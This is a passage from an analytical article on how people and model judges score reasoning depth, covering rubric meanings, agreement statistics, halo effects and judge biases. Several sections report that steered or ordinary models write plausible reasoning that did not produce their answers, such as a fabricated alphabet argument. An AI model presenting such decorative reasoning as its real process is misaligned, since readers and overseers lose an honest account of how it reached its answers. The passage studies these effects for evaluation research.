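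The study reduced the five experts' scores to a majority vote before comparing people with model judges. The researchers note that the more permissive readings dominate that vote. If two experts mark an output "Below Target" and three mark it "On Target", the reference answer is "On Target", and a model judge that marks it "Below Target" counts as wrong.

### Telling a different standard from a mistake

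Having people score the same item twice is a first way to separate settled views from lapses, but neither study has enough repeat scores to do this. No reader in the story study saw the same pair of stories twice. In the drug-discovery study, five experts each scored five outputs a second time and were fairly consistent, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. But that figure pools four dimensions, so the experts may have been consistent about completeness and erratic about scope adherence. For scope adherence alone, there are only 25 pairs of scores.

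Giving the same score repeatedly also can't show that a scorer's view is sound, since someone who misreads a rating scale as running from best to worst will misread it every time.

Stable personal patterns are more informative, provided they carry over to new responses. For example, a team can write Omar's preference for rival causes as a rule and check whether it predicts his next 50 scores. In the story study, one reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. A reader who chose by coin toss in 60 pairs would land within about 13 percentage points of 50% in 95 cases out of 100, so the 80% can't plausibly be noise. That reader consistently liked something about those stories, which may have been their depth but may also have been their style, since GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's.

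The kappas of 0.47 to 0.83 are weaker evidence than they look. As the researchers argue, answering each question at random wouldn't produce them. But a reader who picked a story on a whim and then chose it for every dimension would have a kappa of 1. Answering all six questions on one page makes this kind of halo effect more likely. The readers didn't go to that extreme, since in the three pairs where all seven preferred the same story overall, only three of the seven also found it more complex. Still, some of the apparent consistency may come from readers making their answers match.

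The researchers take those three unanimous pairs as a sign that readers agree when the difference in quality is clear, but the unanimity alone is weak evidence. If all seven readers had tossed coins, about one pair in 64 would be unanimous, and there would be a 7% chance of three or more among the 60. The case for the researchers' interpretation therefore rests on what the readers wrote.

Written reasons can show whether two scorers noticed different things or valued the same thing differently. The readers left 112 comments, and the published examples often give opposing views of the same feature. When readers split 4 to 3 over one pair of stories, one called a story "prose heavy" and "convoluted", while another preferred it because it "delves deeper" into the main character. Both descriptions may be accurate, in which case a reader who wants clarity and a reader who wants characterisation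 would choose differently without either misreading the story.

The drug-discovery study has an even clearer example. Its chosen model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored seven outputs lower on completeness than the majority of experts did. In four of the seven, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a column showing how similar each molecule was to the original. In two of those four, an expert had noted the same omission and still called the output "Complete", so the disagreement didn't come from an oversight. The judge applied the wording of the instructions, while the researchers say the experts were thinking about practical use.

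A scorer's reasons don't prove that the score was careful, since people can justify a careless score after the fact. A team can test the reasons by showing each scorer the evidence that the other relied on. Suppose Omar gave an answer a 2 because he saw no rival cause, and Ruth points to the sentence about the new charge. If Omar says he missed it and changes his score to a 4, his first score was a mistake. But he may say that he read the sentence and that it only mentions the charge without testing it. If Ruth agrees about what the sentence says but keeps her 4, they agree on the facts and are applying different standards.

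The team should have both scorers rescore in private after the discussion, because people sometimes give way to a senior colleague or to whoever is most stubborn. It should also record which scores changed because of something in the text and which changed to avoid conflict. Otherwise, every disagreement settled in discussion will look like a corrected mistake.

A view that passes all these checks can still be a bad reading of the rubric. Ruth might steadily reward answers that mention patients' feelings, explain her reasons well and stand by her scores when challenged. But unless the rubric or the purpose of the scoring gives some support to her reading, she has only a consistent preference. Deciding whether that support is good enough takes judgement, so a statistic alone can't separate a difference in standards from an error.

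### The reply that a benchmark must choose

A practical objection is that even if some disagreement is not error, a leaderboard needs one order, a release rule needs one threshold, and training needs one reward. If Ruth scores one model and Omar scores another, the comparison is partly between the two scorers. Somebody has to choose a standard, and once they have, even a thoughtful scorer who applies a different one is making an error.

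This is largely right, and a team that combines scores instead of choosing a standard still adopts one, without having to defend it. When a team averages Ruth's 4 and Omar's 2, it reports a 3, a level that neither of them thinks describes the answer. In the drug-discovery study, the majority vote favoured the permissive reading of scope, while the rule for ties, which took the lowest score, favoured the strict one.

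But Guerdan and colleagues would let each user of the scores make this choice after the scoring. A company that moderates comments may want to block anything that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a researcher estimating how common toxicity is may want a higher bar. They can apply different thresholds to the same response sets, but not if the scorers had to resolve their doubts privately and the team kept only the result.

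The clinic manager's decision gives her a reason to prefer Omar's standard, but a developer making a general claim about depth has less reason to call either standard an error.

If a team does report the spread, the simplest way is to give the number of scorers who chose each level. "Five gave it a 4 and five gave it a 2" takes hardly more space than "3.0" and can't be mistaken for general lukewarmness. With response sets, the team can report a range for each model. Suppose scorers judge 100 answers from each of two models:

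| | Every scorer accepts "deep" | Some scorers do | No scorer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Second model | 50 | 5 | 45 |

The first model gives deep answers 40% of the time if only undisputed cases count, and 75% if any defensible case counts. For the second model, the figures are 50% and 55%. The second model is therefore better by the strict count and the first by the generous one, which a single percentage for each model would not show. These ranges include any mistakes the scorers made, so a team should first use repeat scoring and discussion to remove as many as it can. The ranges also tend to widen as the team adds scorers, because one dissenter can move an answer into the middle column.

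Teams that have only forced choices can still compare a judge with the whole distribution of human scores instead of the majority's. The measure that Guerdan and colleagues found usually worked best for such data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who gave score $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of the judge's runs that did. If people split evenly between 4 and 2 and so does the judge, $D$ is 0. If the judge gives a 4 in 90% of its runs and a 2 in the rest, $D$ is 0.51. If it never gives a 2, $D$ is infinite. The measure therefore punishes a judge for ignoring a view that many people hold. It has a blind spot, because a judge that picked 4 or 2 at random would match the people perfectly while representing neither Ruth's reading nor Omar's.

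A team that knows what its scorers disagree about can do better by scoring each standard separately. The clinic team, for example, could give one score for sustained argument and another for testing rival causes. Agreement within each standard is then a fair test of the scorers. This works for two standards but wouldn't work for seven readers with seven sets of priorities, and the story researchers describe the groupings among their readers as exploratory. If the models rank in the same order under both standards, Ruth and Omar's disagreement doesn't affect the ranking. Otherwise, the developer would need to say which standard they mean before naming the deeper reasoner.

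## What scorers measure when they score reasoning depth

Scorers attach different meanings to "depth", and many rubrics allow this. Ruth looks for a sustained argument, Omar looks for rival explanations, and other scorers use other standards. In their 2023 judging prompt for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues asked the model judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but they didn't define depth or explain how it differed from level of detail.

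Scorers who define depth differently could still agree on the scores if every definition favoured the same answers.

### Six meanings of depth

Suppose a team has three answers to the clinic question. One is the original four-step argument that the reminders worked. Another is the 17-word reply that suggests the new charge as the cause and proposes checking exempt patients. The last questions the drop itself, because the clinic changed how it records late cancellations. These are plausible scores from 1 to 5 under six meanings of depth:

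| Meaning of depth | Four-step argument | Reply about the charge | Answer about the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connected steps | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cognitive level | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rival explanations weighed | 2 | 4 | 2 or 4 |
| Mechanism explained | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Insight | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Length | 4 | 1 | 1 |

No answer comes first on every row, and each comes first, or joint first, on at least one.

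Even counting steps takes some interpretation. Ruth counts four because all four statements support the conclusion. But if each step has to depend on the one before it, there are far fewer. The reminders would still have begun in March even if missed appointments had never dropped, and the two claims about forgetting don't depend on either date. In a twenty-step proof where each line uses the previous one, a single error can invalidate every later line.

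Teachers have two well-known schemes for classifying cognitive level. The revised version of Benjamin Bloom's taxonomy rises through remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Norman Webb's Depth of Knowledge has four levels, from recall to extended thinking. Webb's levels describe what a task demands, so all three clinic answers would get the same level, no matter how shallow any of them was. The depth anchors that Tseng and colleagues rewrote were also for questions, not answers.

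*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth et al., 2017) divides argument quality into 15 dimensions, two of which roughly match the distinction between Ruth and Omar. An argument has local sufficiency if its premises give enough support to its conclusion, and global sufficiency if it adequately rebuts the objections one could anticipate. The four-step argument arguably has local sufficiency, but it lacks global sufficiency.

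The four-step argument explains a mechanism, since it describes how a reminder on the day prevents forgetting. The short reply doesn't describe how a charge would change anyone's behaviour, though most readers can infer this. Insight is harder to anchor because it depends on what the reader already knows. A manager who had ordered the change in record-keeping might find the third answer obvious.

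Real model outputs can also do well on one of these meanings and poorly on another. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which Rao and others (2026), a different team from the one behind *Autorubric*, evaluated 21 models on 29 clinical vignettes. The models did best on final diagnosis and management, and worst on early reasoning and listing the possible diagnoses. They often settled on one diagnosis while others were still possible, so a model could be right without weighing the alternatives.

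The length of a trace can vary independently of the other qualities scorers measure. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows traces in which Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning solved a simple sum in a few lines and then repeated phrases such as "I'll produce answer" for about 8,000 characters.

### Agreement on facts, logic and insight

If depth is harder to score than correctness, agreement should be lower for it when the same scorers judge the same responses. One widely relevant comparison comes from October 2025. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, compared three model judges with human experts on 120 responses. The judges gave −1, 0 or 1 for factual correctness, for whether the reasoning logically supported the answer, and for the structure of the reasoning. These are the quadratic-weighted kappas:

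| Model judge | Facts | Logic | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.871 | 0.829 | 0.620 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.845 | 0.791 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.869 | 0.656 | 0.557 |

Lu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1. Structure here meant organisation and clarity, and the judge was instructed to ignore whether the content was true or supported the answer, so a well-organised but shallow argument would score highly. This limits what DeepSeek-R1's drop from 0.87 to 0.62 shows about depth, although it looks like the expected pattern.

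Disagreement between people doesn't explain the gap either. Two experts scored the responses independently and agreed more than 94% of the time on all three dimensions. Lu and colleagues then removed the items on which the experts differed, so the kappas measure only how well each judge matched the scores both experts gave.

The sample may have made facts and logic easier to score as well. For two-thirds of it, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to push it towards accepting or rejecting a statement, which produced many obvious errors. The judge also received the correct final answer, which helps more with checking facts than with rating structure.

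Mathematical proofs allow a closer comparison because experts can judge both the result and the argument. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, graders made yes/no judgments about model-written proofs. On 18 questions with several graders, they agreed 93.7% of the time about whether the end result was correct, but 68.9% of the time about mathematical insight and 66.7% about incorrect logic. Every category had two score levels, so the number of levels can't explain the difference.

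These are raw percentages, so the agreement beyond chance depends on how often graders said "yes". If they said "yes" half the time, the kappas would be about 0.87 for the result, 0.38 for insight and 0.33 for incorrect logic. If they credited 80% of proofs with insight, they would agree on 68% by chance, and the kappa for insight would be close to zero. Some disagreements came from gaps in knowledge, such as when one grader didn't know that a theorem the model cited was real.

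In *IMProofBench*, graders agreed no better about incorrect logic than about insight. The sharp difference in agreement is therefore between the end result and the argument for it, and depth may not be unusually hard to grade compared with other parts of the argument.

Marking a whole proof right or wrong seems easier. The human judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), who had guidelines for minor omissions and shortcuts, flagged fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain. That shows confidence more than agreement, since two judges can be certain of opposite verdicts. Graders can still disagree about proofs when they have to decide how much an imperfect one is worth. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts gave exactly the same grade to only 32.3% of 65 answers.

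In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same score for solution quality 87% of the time. When they differed, it was often because one of them had missed an error. A model grader gave the same score as the graduates 67% of the time and the same score as the undergraduates 63% of the time. It often found the same mistakes but treated them as more serious, and it marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. Checking for errors more carefully would help the assistants agree with each other, but they and the model had different standards for how much reasoning a student must write out.

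Averages can hide differences between scorers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The correlation was 0.87 across 170 internal models. The paper still recommends human checks on individual grades.

In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, experts and a model judge gave GPT-5 almost the same accuracy on graduate-level proofs, 81% and 82%. Yet chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between individual experts and the judge was between 0.48 and 0.64. They also diagnosed some failures differently, so a developer could trust the accuracy figure and still fix the wrong fault. On one topic, the experts mostly saw hallucinations where the judge mostly saw the wrong algorithm. On another, the judge mostly saw incomplete reasoning but the experts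 did not.

Narrower definitions can help people agree about the argument itself. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), two experts scored explanations of steps in logic problems for consistency, clarity, justification and subgoaling (roughly, relating a step to a later goal). They agreed strongly on all four. A model using the same rubric gave similar scores for consistency and clarity but scored the other two too high. Its average for subgoaling was 2.47 out of 4, compared with the experts' 1.66. Justification and subgoaling are closer to depth than clarity is, so these results suggest that people can score such qualities reliably and that a model may not match them.

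Results for separate dimensions can look more precise than they are. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) built ARIA-Rubrics, six automatic measures for models that reason about sound, and compared them with people's overall ratings of the reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.563 for grounding (whether the sounds a model names are in the recording), 0.382 for step causality (whether each step makes the correct answer more predictable), and 0.164 for progress (whether each step follows from the last). All six measures together reached 0.671.

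The raters gave only one score per trace, so the study doesn't measure agreement on grounding or progress separately and can't show that people recognise one but not the other. The p-values for these three measures match a sample of 18 data points, the number of averages from nine models on two benchmarks. With 18 points, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.13 to 0.82 for grounding and −0.33 to 0.59 for progress, which overlap too much to rank the two.

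### When separate scores move together

A rubric with four dimensions may measure only one or two things. Pathak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, score reasoning traces from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. They defined faithfulness as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, and utility as how much each step contributes to the solution. Across 54 model-benchmark pairs, faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations with one another of 0.90 to 0.98. Factuality's rank correlations with those three were only 0.35 to 0.61.

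The overlap was so strong that ranking models by faithfulness alone gave nearly the same order as using all four dimensions, with a correlation of 0.994. Pathak and colleagues describe the three overlapping dimensions as a single axis of logical quality. Adding a depth score that overlapped as much would make the rubric longer without giving developers new information.

Part of the overlap between faithfulness and coherence comes from their definitions. A trace loses marks for faithfulness if it makes an unjustified leap, and for coherence if it lacks connecting logic. One gap in an argument will therefore often lower both scores, even when the scorer considers them separately.

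Averaging can also exaggerate the overlap. Suppose two dimensions rise and fall together from one model to another but have nothing to do with each other among a single model's traces. If the variance is the same for both dimensions, their correlation across averages of $n$ traces is

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}/n}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between models and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ the variance among one model's traces. If these are 1 and 4, the correlation is 0.20 for single traces but 0.93 for averages of 50. So a correlation of 0.95 between two dimensions across models doesn't show that a scorer would fail to distinguish them in one answer.

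The judge scored all four dimensions in response to one prompt, so its scores could also reflect the trace as a whole rather than each dimension separately. The scores didn't always match, though. The repetitive Phi-4-Reasoning traces got 5 for factuality on the arithmetic problems but only 1 or 2 on the other three dimensions. In another example, a small DeepSeek model miscalculated a common factor, identified the conflict, and recalculated it several times before reaching the right answer. The judge gave that trace a 2 on all four dimensions. A scorer who counts checking one's work as part of deep reasoning might have scored it higher.

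Ten people scored 500 of the traces, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the judge's. That figure pools all four dimensions, so it can't show whether people also find faithfulness, coherence and utility hard to separate. It also can't show whether two people would agree, because only one person scored each trace.

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o judged chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, style, safety and conciseness. In a factor analysis of 12,000 individual judgments, correctness, completeness and style all loaded heavily on one factor, at 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. The full set of loadings implies a correlation of about 0.90 between completeness and style, and 0.81 between correctness and style. Averaging across models can't explain this overlap, because the data are individual judgments. Safety and conciseness were largely separate from that factor,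 so GPT-4o wasn't simply giving each answer the same score on all five criteria.

Feuer and colleagues found an even stronger collapse in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), a study of popular model judges on the same benchmark, Arena-Hard Auto. Correlations between factors were above 0.93 for most criteria. But for one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the criteria explained less than 10% of the variance in its overall verdicts.

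Lu and colleagues' main experiment suggests how this might happen inside a model. They looked at a model's internal activations while it judged statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found a direction that separated statements it supported from ones it opposed. The same direction closely tracked its judgments of whether words were positive or negative and whether simple claims about the alphabet were true. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the ratings of news headlines in all eight models they tested.

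If a model judge relies on a general signal of approval like this, anything that strengthens it could raise the judge's scores for clarity, accuracy and depth together. Lu and colleagues didn't test rubric scoring, though, and the directions for different tasks were related but not identical.

### How to recognise a halo effect

Several programs calculate the measures in ARIA-Rubrics, so there is no single judge whose impression of an answer could cause an ordinary halo effect. Li and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.951 between step causality and progress, and 0.916 between coherence and substance. Better models may do well on both measures in each pair. Formatting may also contribute to the second correlation, because a model that leaves out a required section gets zero for coherence and loses marks for substance.

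The most direct test is to change one quality and leave the others alone. A team could rewrite the four-step clinic answer in clumsy sentences without changing its argument. Clarity scores should fall, while depth scores should stay the same. If depth scores also fall, even though scorers could still follow the argument, then the prose has influenced them. The team could then add a tested rival cause in equally plain prose and check that depth scores rise, as they should under Omar's definition, while clarity scores don't.

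A team can also compare dimensions across scorers. Suppose two people each score the same answers for depth and clarity, with these correlations:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One scorer's depth and the same scorer's clarity | 0.85 |
| One scorer's depth and the other scorer's clarity | 0.45 |
| The two scorers' depth scores | 0.50 |
| The two scorers' clarity scores | 0.72 |

One person's mood or general impression can't directly affect the other's scores, so the 0.45 is better evidence that the qualities occur together. It is an underestimate because both sets of scores contain error. The standard correction divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

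$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.72}} = 0.75$$

In this example, clear answers do tend to be deep. But clarity and depth scores correlate much more strongly when they come from the same scorer (0.85) than when they come from different scorers (0.45), which points to a halo effect as well. One scorer's depth scores also predict the other's depth scores (0.50) hardly better than they predict the other's clarity scores (0.45), so the depth scores carry little information about depth that the clarity scores don't already provide.

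This comparison can't detect a halo effect that all the scorers share. If fluent prose raises everyone's scores for both depth and clarity, one person's depth scores will predict another's clarity scores for that reason alone. The only way to detect this is to rewrite the answers, changing their fluency but not their reasoning, and see whether the depth scores change.

A team using a model judge can request a score for each dimension separately, as Rao and Callison-Burch do. Pathak and colleagues' study would be easy to repeat this way. If the correlations fell well below 0.90, the shared prompt would be partly responsible for the original result. If they didn't fall, the cause could still be the definitions, the traces or the judge's reaction to the same text.

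### From agreement to validity

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse: one about expressed reasoning, meaning what a response shows, and one about faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Even if scorers agree about depth and have shown that they aren't simply rewarding clarity, their scores could support one of these claims and not the other.

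The distinction between a written explanation and the thinking behind it matters less for tools that score people's notes, which generally assume that the explanation is a meaningful account of the writer's thinking. One such tool is R-IDEA, on which o1-preview scored almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues consider this assumption much less safe for a language model. They also note that nobody has established R-IDEA's reliability for scoring model outputs in general.

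Even a claim about the reasoning a model expresses can be wrong if the rubric rewards the presence of an item more than its quality. In ExpertLongBench, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used experts' checklists to evaluate long documents from 11 tasks in nine fields. On average, models covered more than two-thirds of the items. But the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 on F1, which combines completeness with correctness, and coverage was weakly correlated with accuracy. Ruan and colleagues concluded that high coverage can make an incorrect answer look like an expert's.

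An answer that invented the new charge could likewise earn marks for depth on the clinic checklist. The weak correlation in ExpertLongBench supports scoring correctness separately and checking the facts an argument depends on, but it isn't an estimate for depth scores, because ExpertLongBench didn't measure depth.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

To test a claim about faithfulness, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

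*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a simple version with 100 multiple-choice medical questions. A model answers each question and explains its reasoning. The researchers then blank out one step at a time and run the model again. They count a step as causal if removing it changes the answer. Jiang and colleagues report that only about 10% of steps were causal in this sense. Removing a step improved the answers about as often as it made them worse.

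The nine-tenths of the reasoning that this result classes as non-causal may still affect the answer, because removing one step at a time can miss redundant steps. Suppose a patient has two test results, either of which is enough for the diagnosis. If the model mentions both, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither counts as causal, even though removing both might change it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same problem outside medicine. In the vast majority of cases, changing a single step had no meaningful effect, which the paper attributes to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from the remaining steps.

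*Faithful or Just Plausible?* also tested only three commercial models on multiple-choice questions, where a model may recognise the right option without much reasoning. The one-tenth figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much reasoning matters in general, but it is still a good reason not to treat the number of steps as a measure of how much thinking the answer required.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found another reason by tracking how probable a model's final answer was after each step. The model typically moved from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping near the transition shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance.

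Under Ruth's definition, the longer version might earn a higher depth score even though the extra steps didn't help the model reach its answer. But a late step can be useful without changing the answer. A check that finds no mistake, for example, may help a reader decide whether the answer is safe to act on.

Other researchers have changed the question instead of the reasoning. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) edited a clinically meaningful detail in medical questions and checked whether the new detail appeared in the reasoning. It appeared in only 10.5% of cases, and the answer also changed in response in only 2.9%. The answer often didn't need to change, because the original one was still defensible after most of the more destructive edits. Even so, reasoning that rarely includes such details does not seem to consider the patient closely. Most of the models were small by current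 standards, so newer ones may do better.

An unchanged answer can count for or against a model's reasoning, depending on the test. Li and colleagues gave audio models a misleading chain of reasoning about a recording of a parrot. GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the correct answer and justified it with evidence from the recording, which the researchers counted as genuine reasoning. In the step-removal test, an unchanged answer counts against the reasoning. Both interpretations can be right, because the first test measures whether a model resists a bad argument it was given, while the second measures whether its answer depends on its own reasoning.

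Written reasoning can also persuade readers when it didn't produce the conclusion. When Lu and colleagues pushed models towards a false answer, the models often wrote reasoning to match. One argued that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary because "i" comes before "h". On debatable statements, 66.7% of the main model's arguments still counted as sound under the strongest push towards opposing the statement, and 36.7% under the strongest push towards supporting it. To a scorer reading only the text, the model would appear to have reasoned its way to a conclusion that the researchers had steered.

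Whether that argument produced the model's answer may not matter much to the clinic manager, because she can check the patients who were exempt from the charge either way. But a developer who claims that a model reasons deeply is making a claim about how the model reaches its answers, and high depth scores can't establish that without tests like these.

People also find it hard to judge whether extra reasoning adds anything. In *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians reviewed 35 traces from a model that diagnoses problems in maternal and child health. A trace counted as overthinking if it went through the possible diagnoses at least three times without new information, and the clinicians had to support that verdict with a quotation. They agreed on 22 of the 35 traces (kappa = 0.222). For underthinking, they agreed on 21 (kappa = −0.017); one clinician flagged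 13 traces and the other flagged 3.

| | Flagged by clinician 1 | Flagged by clinician 2 | Flagged by both | Agreed | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 15 | 12 | 7 | 22 of 35 | 0.222 |
| Underthinking | 13 | 3 | 1 | 21 of 35 | −0.017 |
| Missed critical information | 3 | 1 | 0 | 31 of 35 | −0.045 |

Underthinking is probably the closest of these to a lack of depth, but 35 traces are too few to show that it is harder to judge than overthinking. The approximate 95% intervals are −0.11 to 0.56 for overthinking and −0.43 to 0.40 for underthinking. The kappa for missed information is low mostly because both clinicians rarely flagged it. Adewuyi and colleagues also chose the traces to include many failures and let the clinicians see an automatic verdict on each diagnosis, so these figures may not apply to ordinary traces or to blind scoring.

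The overthinking result suggests that clear wording isn't enough to make scorers agree. The rubric specified a number of repetitions and required evidence from the text, but the clinicians still disagreed on 13 traces. They may have differed about whether a second look at the same symptom counts as new information. Scorers have to make the same judgment before calling a long argument deep.

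## Whether model judges remove the variation or hide it

If a single model judge had scored the 35 medical traces for overthinking, there would have been no disagreement to report. The judge might have applied the rubric more consistently than the two clinicians did, which would be an improvement. But it might instead have settled every doubtful case in its own way, and people using the scores would then have less reason to suspect a problem.

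### The case for model judges

A single judge with one set of instructions can score every developer's model, so no model gets a lower score because its scorer was stricter. Fatigue doesn't affect the judge's scores, and if each answer goes in a separate request, a strong answer can't make the next one seem worse by comparison. When the rubric's author rewrites an anchor, the judge can rescore thousands of answers, which few teams would ask people to do.

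Teams can also experiment more freely on a model judge than on people. They can swap the order of two answers or reword an anchor, then score everything again without the earlier scores influencing the new ones. Much of the evidence about model judges' faults exists because these judges are easy to test. People may have some of the same faults, but researchers seldom ask them to score the same AI output twice.

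With a concrete rubric, model judges can agree with each other at least as well as people do. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models keep to the norms of research integrity when a prompt pushes them not to. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from the first half of 2026, applied its decision rubric with a kappa of 0.94 on the 20,548 responses that both managed to judge. Three people labelled 1,000 responses with the same rubric, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.85 to 0.89. Agreement was lowest, among both people and model judges, on prompts that the benchmark classes as covert. Whether a response breaks a research norm is a more concrete question than how deep its reasoning is, so these figures show how well judges can agree under good conditions.

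### Whether a judge repeats its scores

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each, with identical instructions and settings. The judges first decided whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles, and then chose the better of two chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well each judge agreed with itself:

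| Judge | Released | Summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | January 2025 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. When the judges graded summaries from 1 to 5, all three had low self-consistency on fluency, but DeepSeek and Qwen3 were much more consistent on coherence.

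Newer models look far more consistent as judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the MT-Bench comparisons with 17 judges released between July 2024 and March 2026, and alpha ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. But they set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness, while Haldar and Hockenmaier kept the randomness in their main runs. Comparing the two studies therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better models.

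Turning off the randomness can also hide a judge's uncertainty. If a judge gives the clinic answer a 4 in 60% of its runs and a 2 in the other 40%, it might give a 4 every time at temperature 0. Its self-consistency would then be perfect, and the team wouldn't learn that the answer was a close call.

Combining the results of repeated runs makes use of the same randomness. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test on summaries, a majority vote over three runs raised Qwen3's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% and DeepSeek's from 69.8% to 72.3%. They also report that turning off the randomness lowers accuracy, but the losses were at most 0.7 percentage points, about as much as accuracy varied from run to run.

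### Stable scores from a biased judge

Repeating a judge's scoring doesn't reveal a bias that affects every run the same way. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the most repeatable judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model from April 2025, with an alpha of 0.992. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 36.7% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

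Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. It was 0.192 for Qwen3-8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), which had an alpha of 0.988. The changed verdicts are easier to interpret than this measure. If Qwen had chosen the first answer every time its verdict changed, the first answer would still have won only about 59% of the MT-Bench comparisons, so a bias of 0.192 must also reflect something else, perhaps how the measure counts ties.

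The best recent judges are largely free of position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both February 2026) on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs, though it still changed those of GPT-5.4 (March 2026) on 10.5%. A team can score each pair in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts match. This keeps the bias from deciding the result and shows how often the judge's verdicts are inconsistent.

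The audit found almost no sign of the length effect. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions for comparing pairs, so this result doesn't rule out a length effect in judges that grade single answers for depth.

### Raw agreement and corrected agreement

The full audit covers 21 judges, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where the reference verdicts are experts' preferences, raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. These are the figures for six of them:

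| Judge | Released | MT-Bench raw | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench raw | JudgeBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

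Norman and colleagues attribute the gap on MT-Bench to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts: the first answer, the second answer or a tie. If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be one-third, and raw agreement of 0.85 would give

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.78$$

That is well above the 0.51 reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably because the raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.51 would correspond to raw agreement of about 0.67 across all the pairs, so roughly half the gap comes from the missing ties. Leaving them out makes the judge look better, because people had no clear preference on those pairs.

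Chance agreement alone usually produces a smaller gap between raw agreement and kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, which is about the kappa expected at that level of agreement if two verdicts are equally common. On RewardBench, the third benchmark in Norman and colleagues' audit, the average gap was about 10 points.

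A kappa of 0.5 on MT-Bench is less poor than it sounds, because chance-corrected agreement between people is also modest. On 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human votes, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that people agreed with each other 82.7% of the time, with an alpha of only 0.478. Alpha between people and Qwen3-32B was 0.426. These alphas aren't strictly comparable with Norman and colleagues' kappas, but they suggest that good model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

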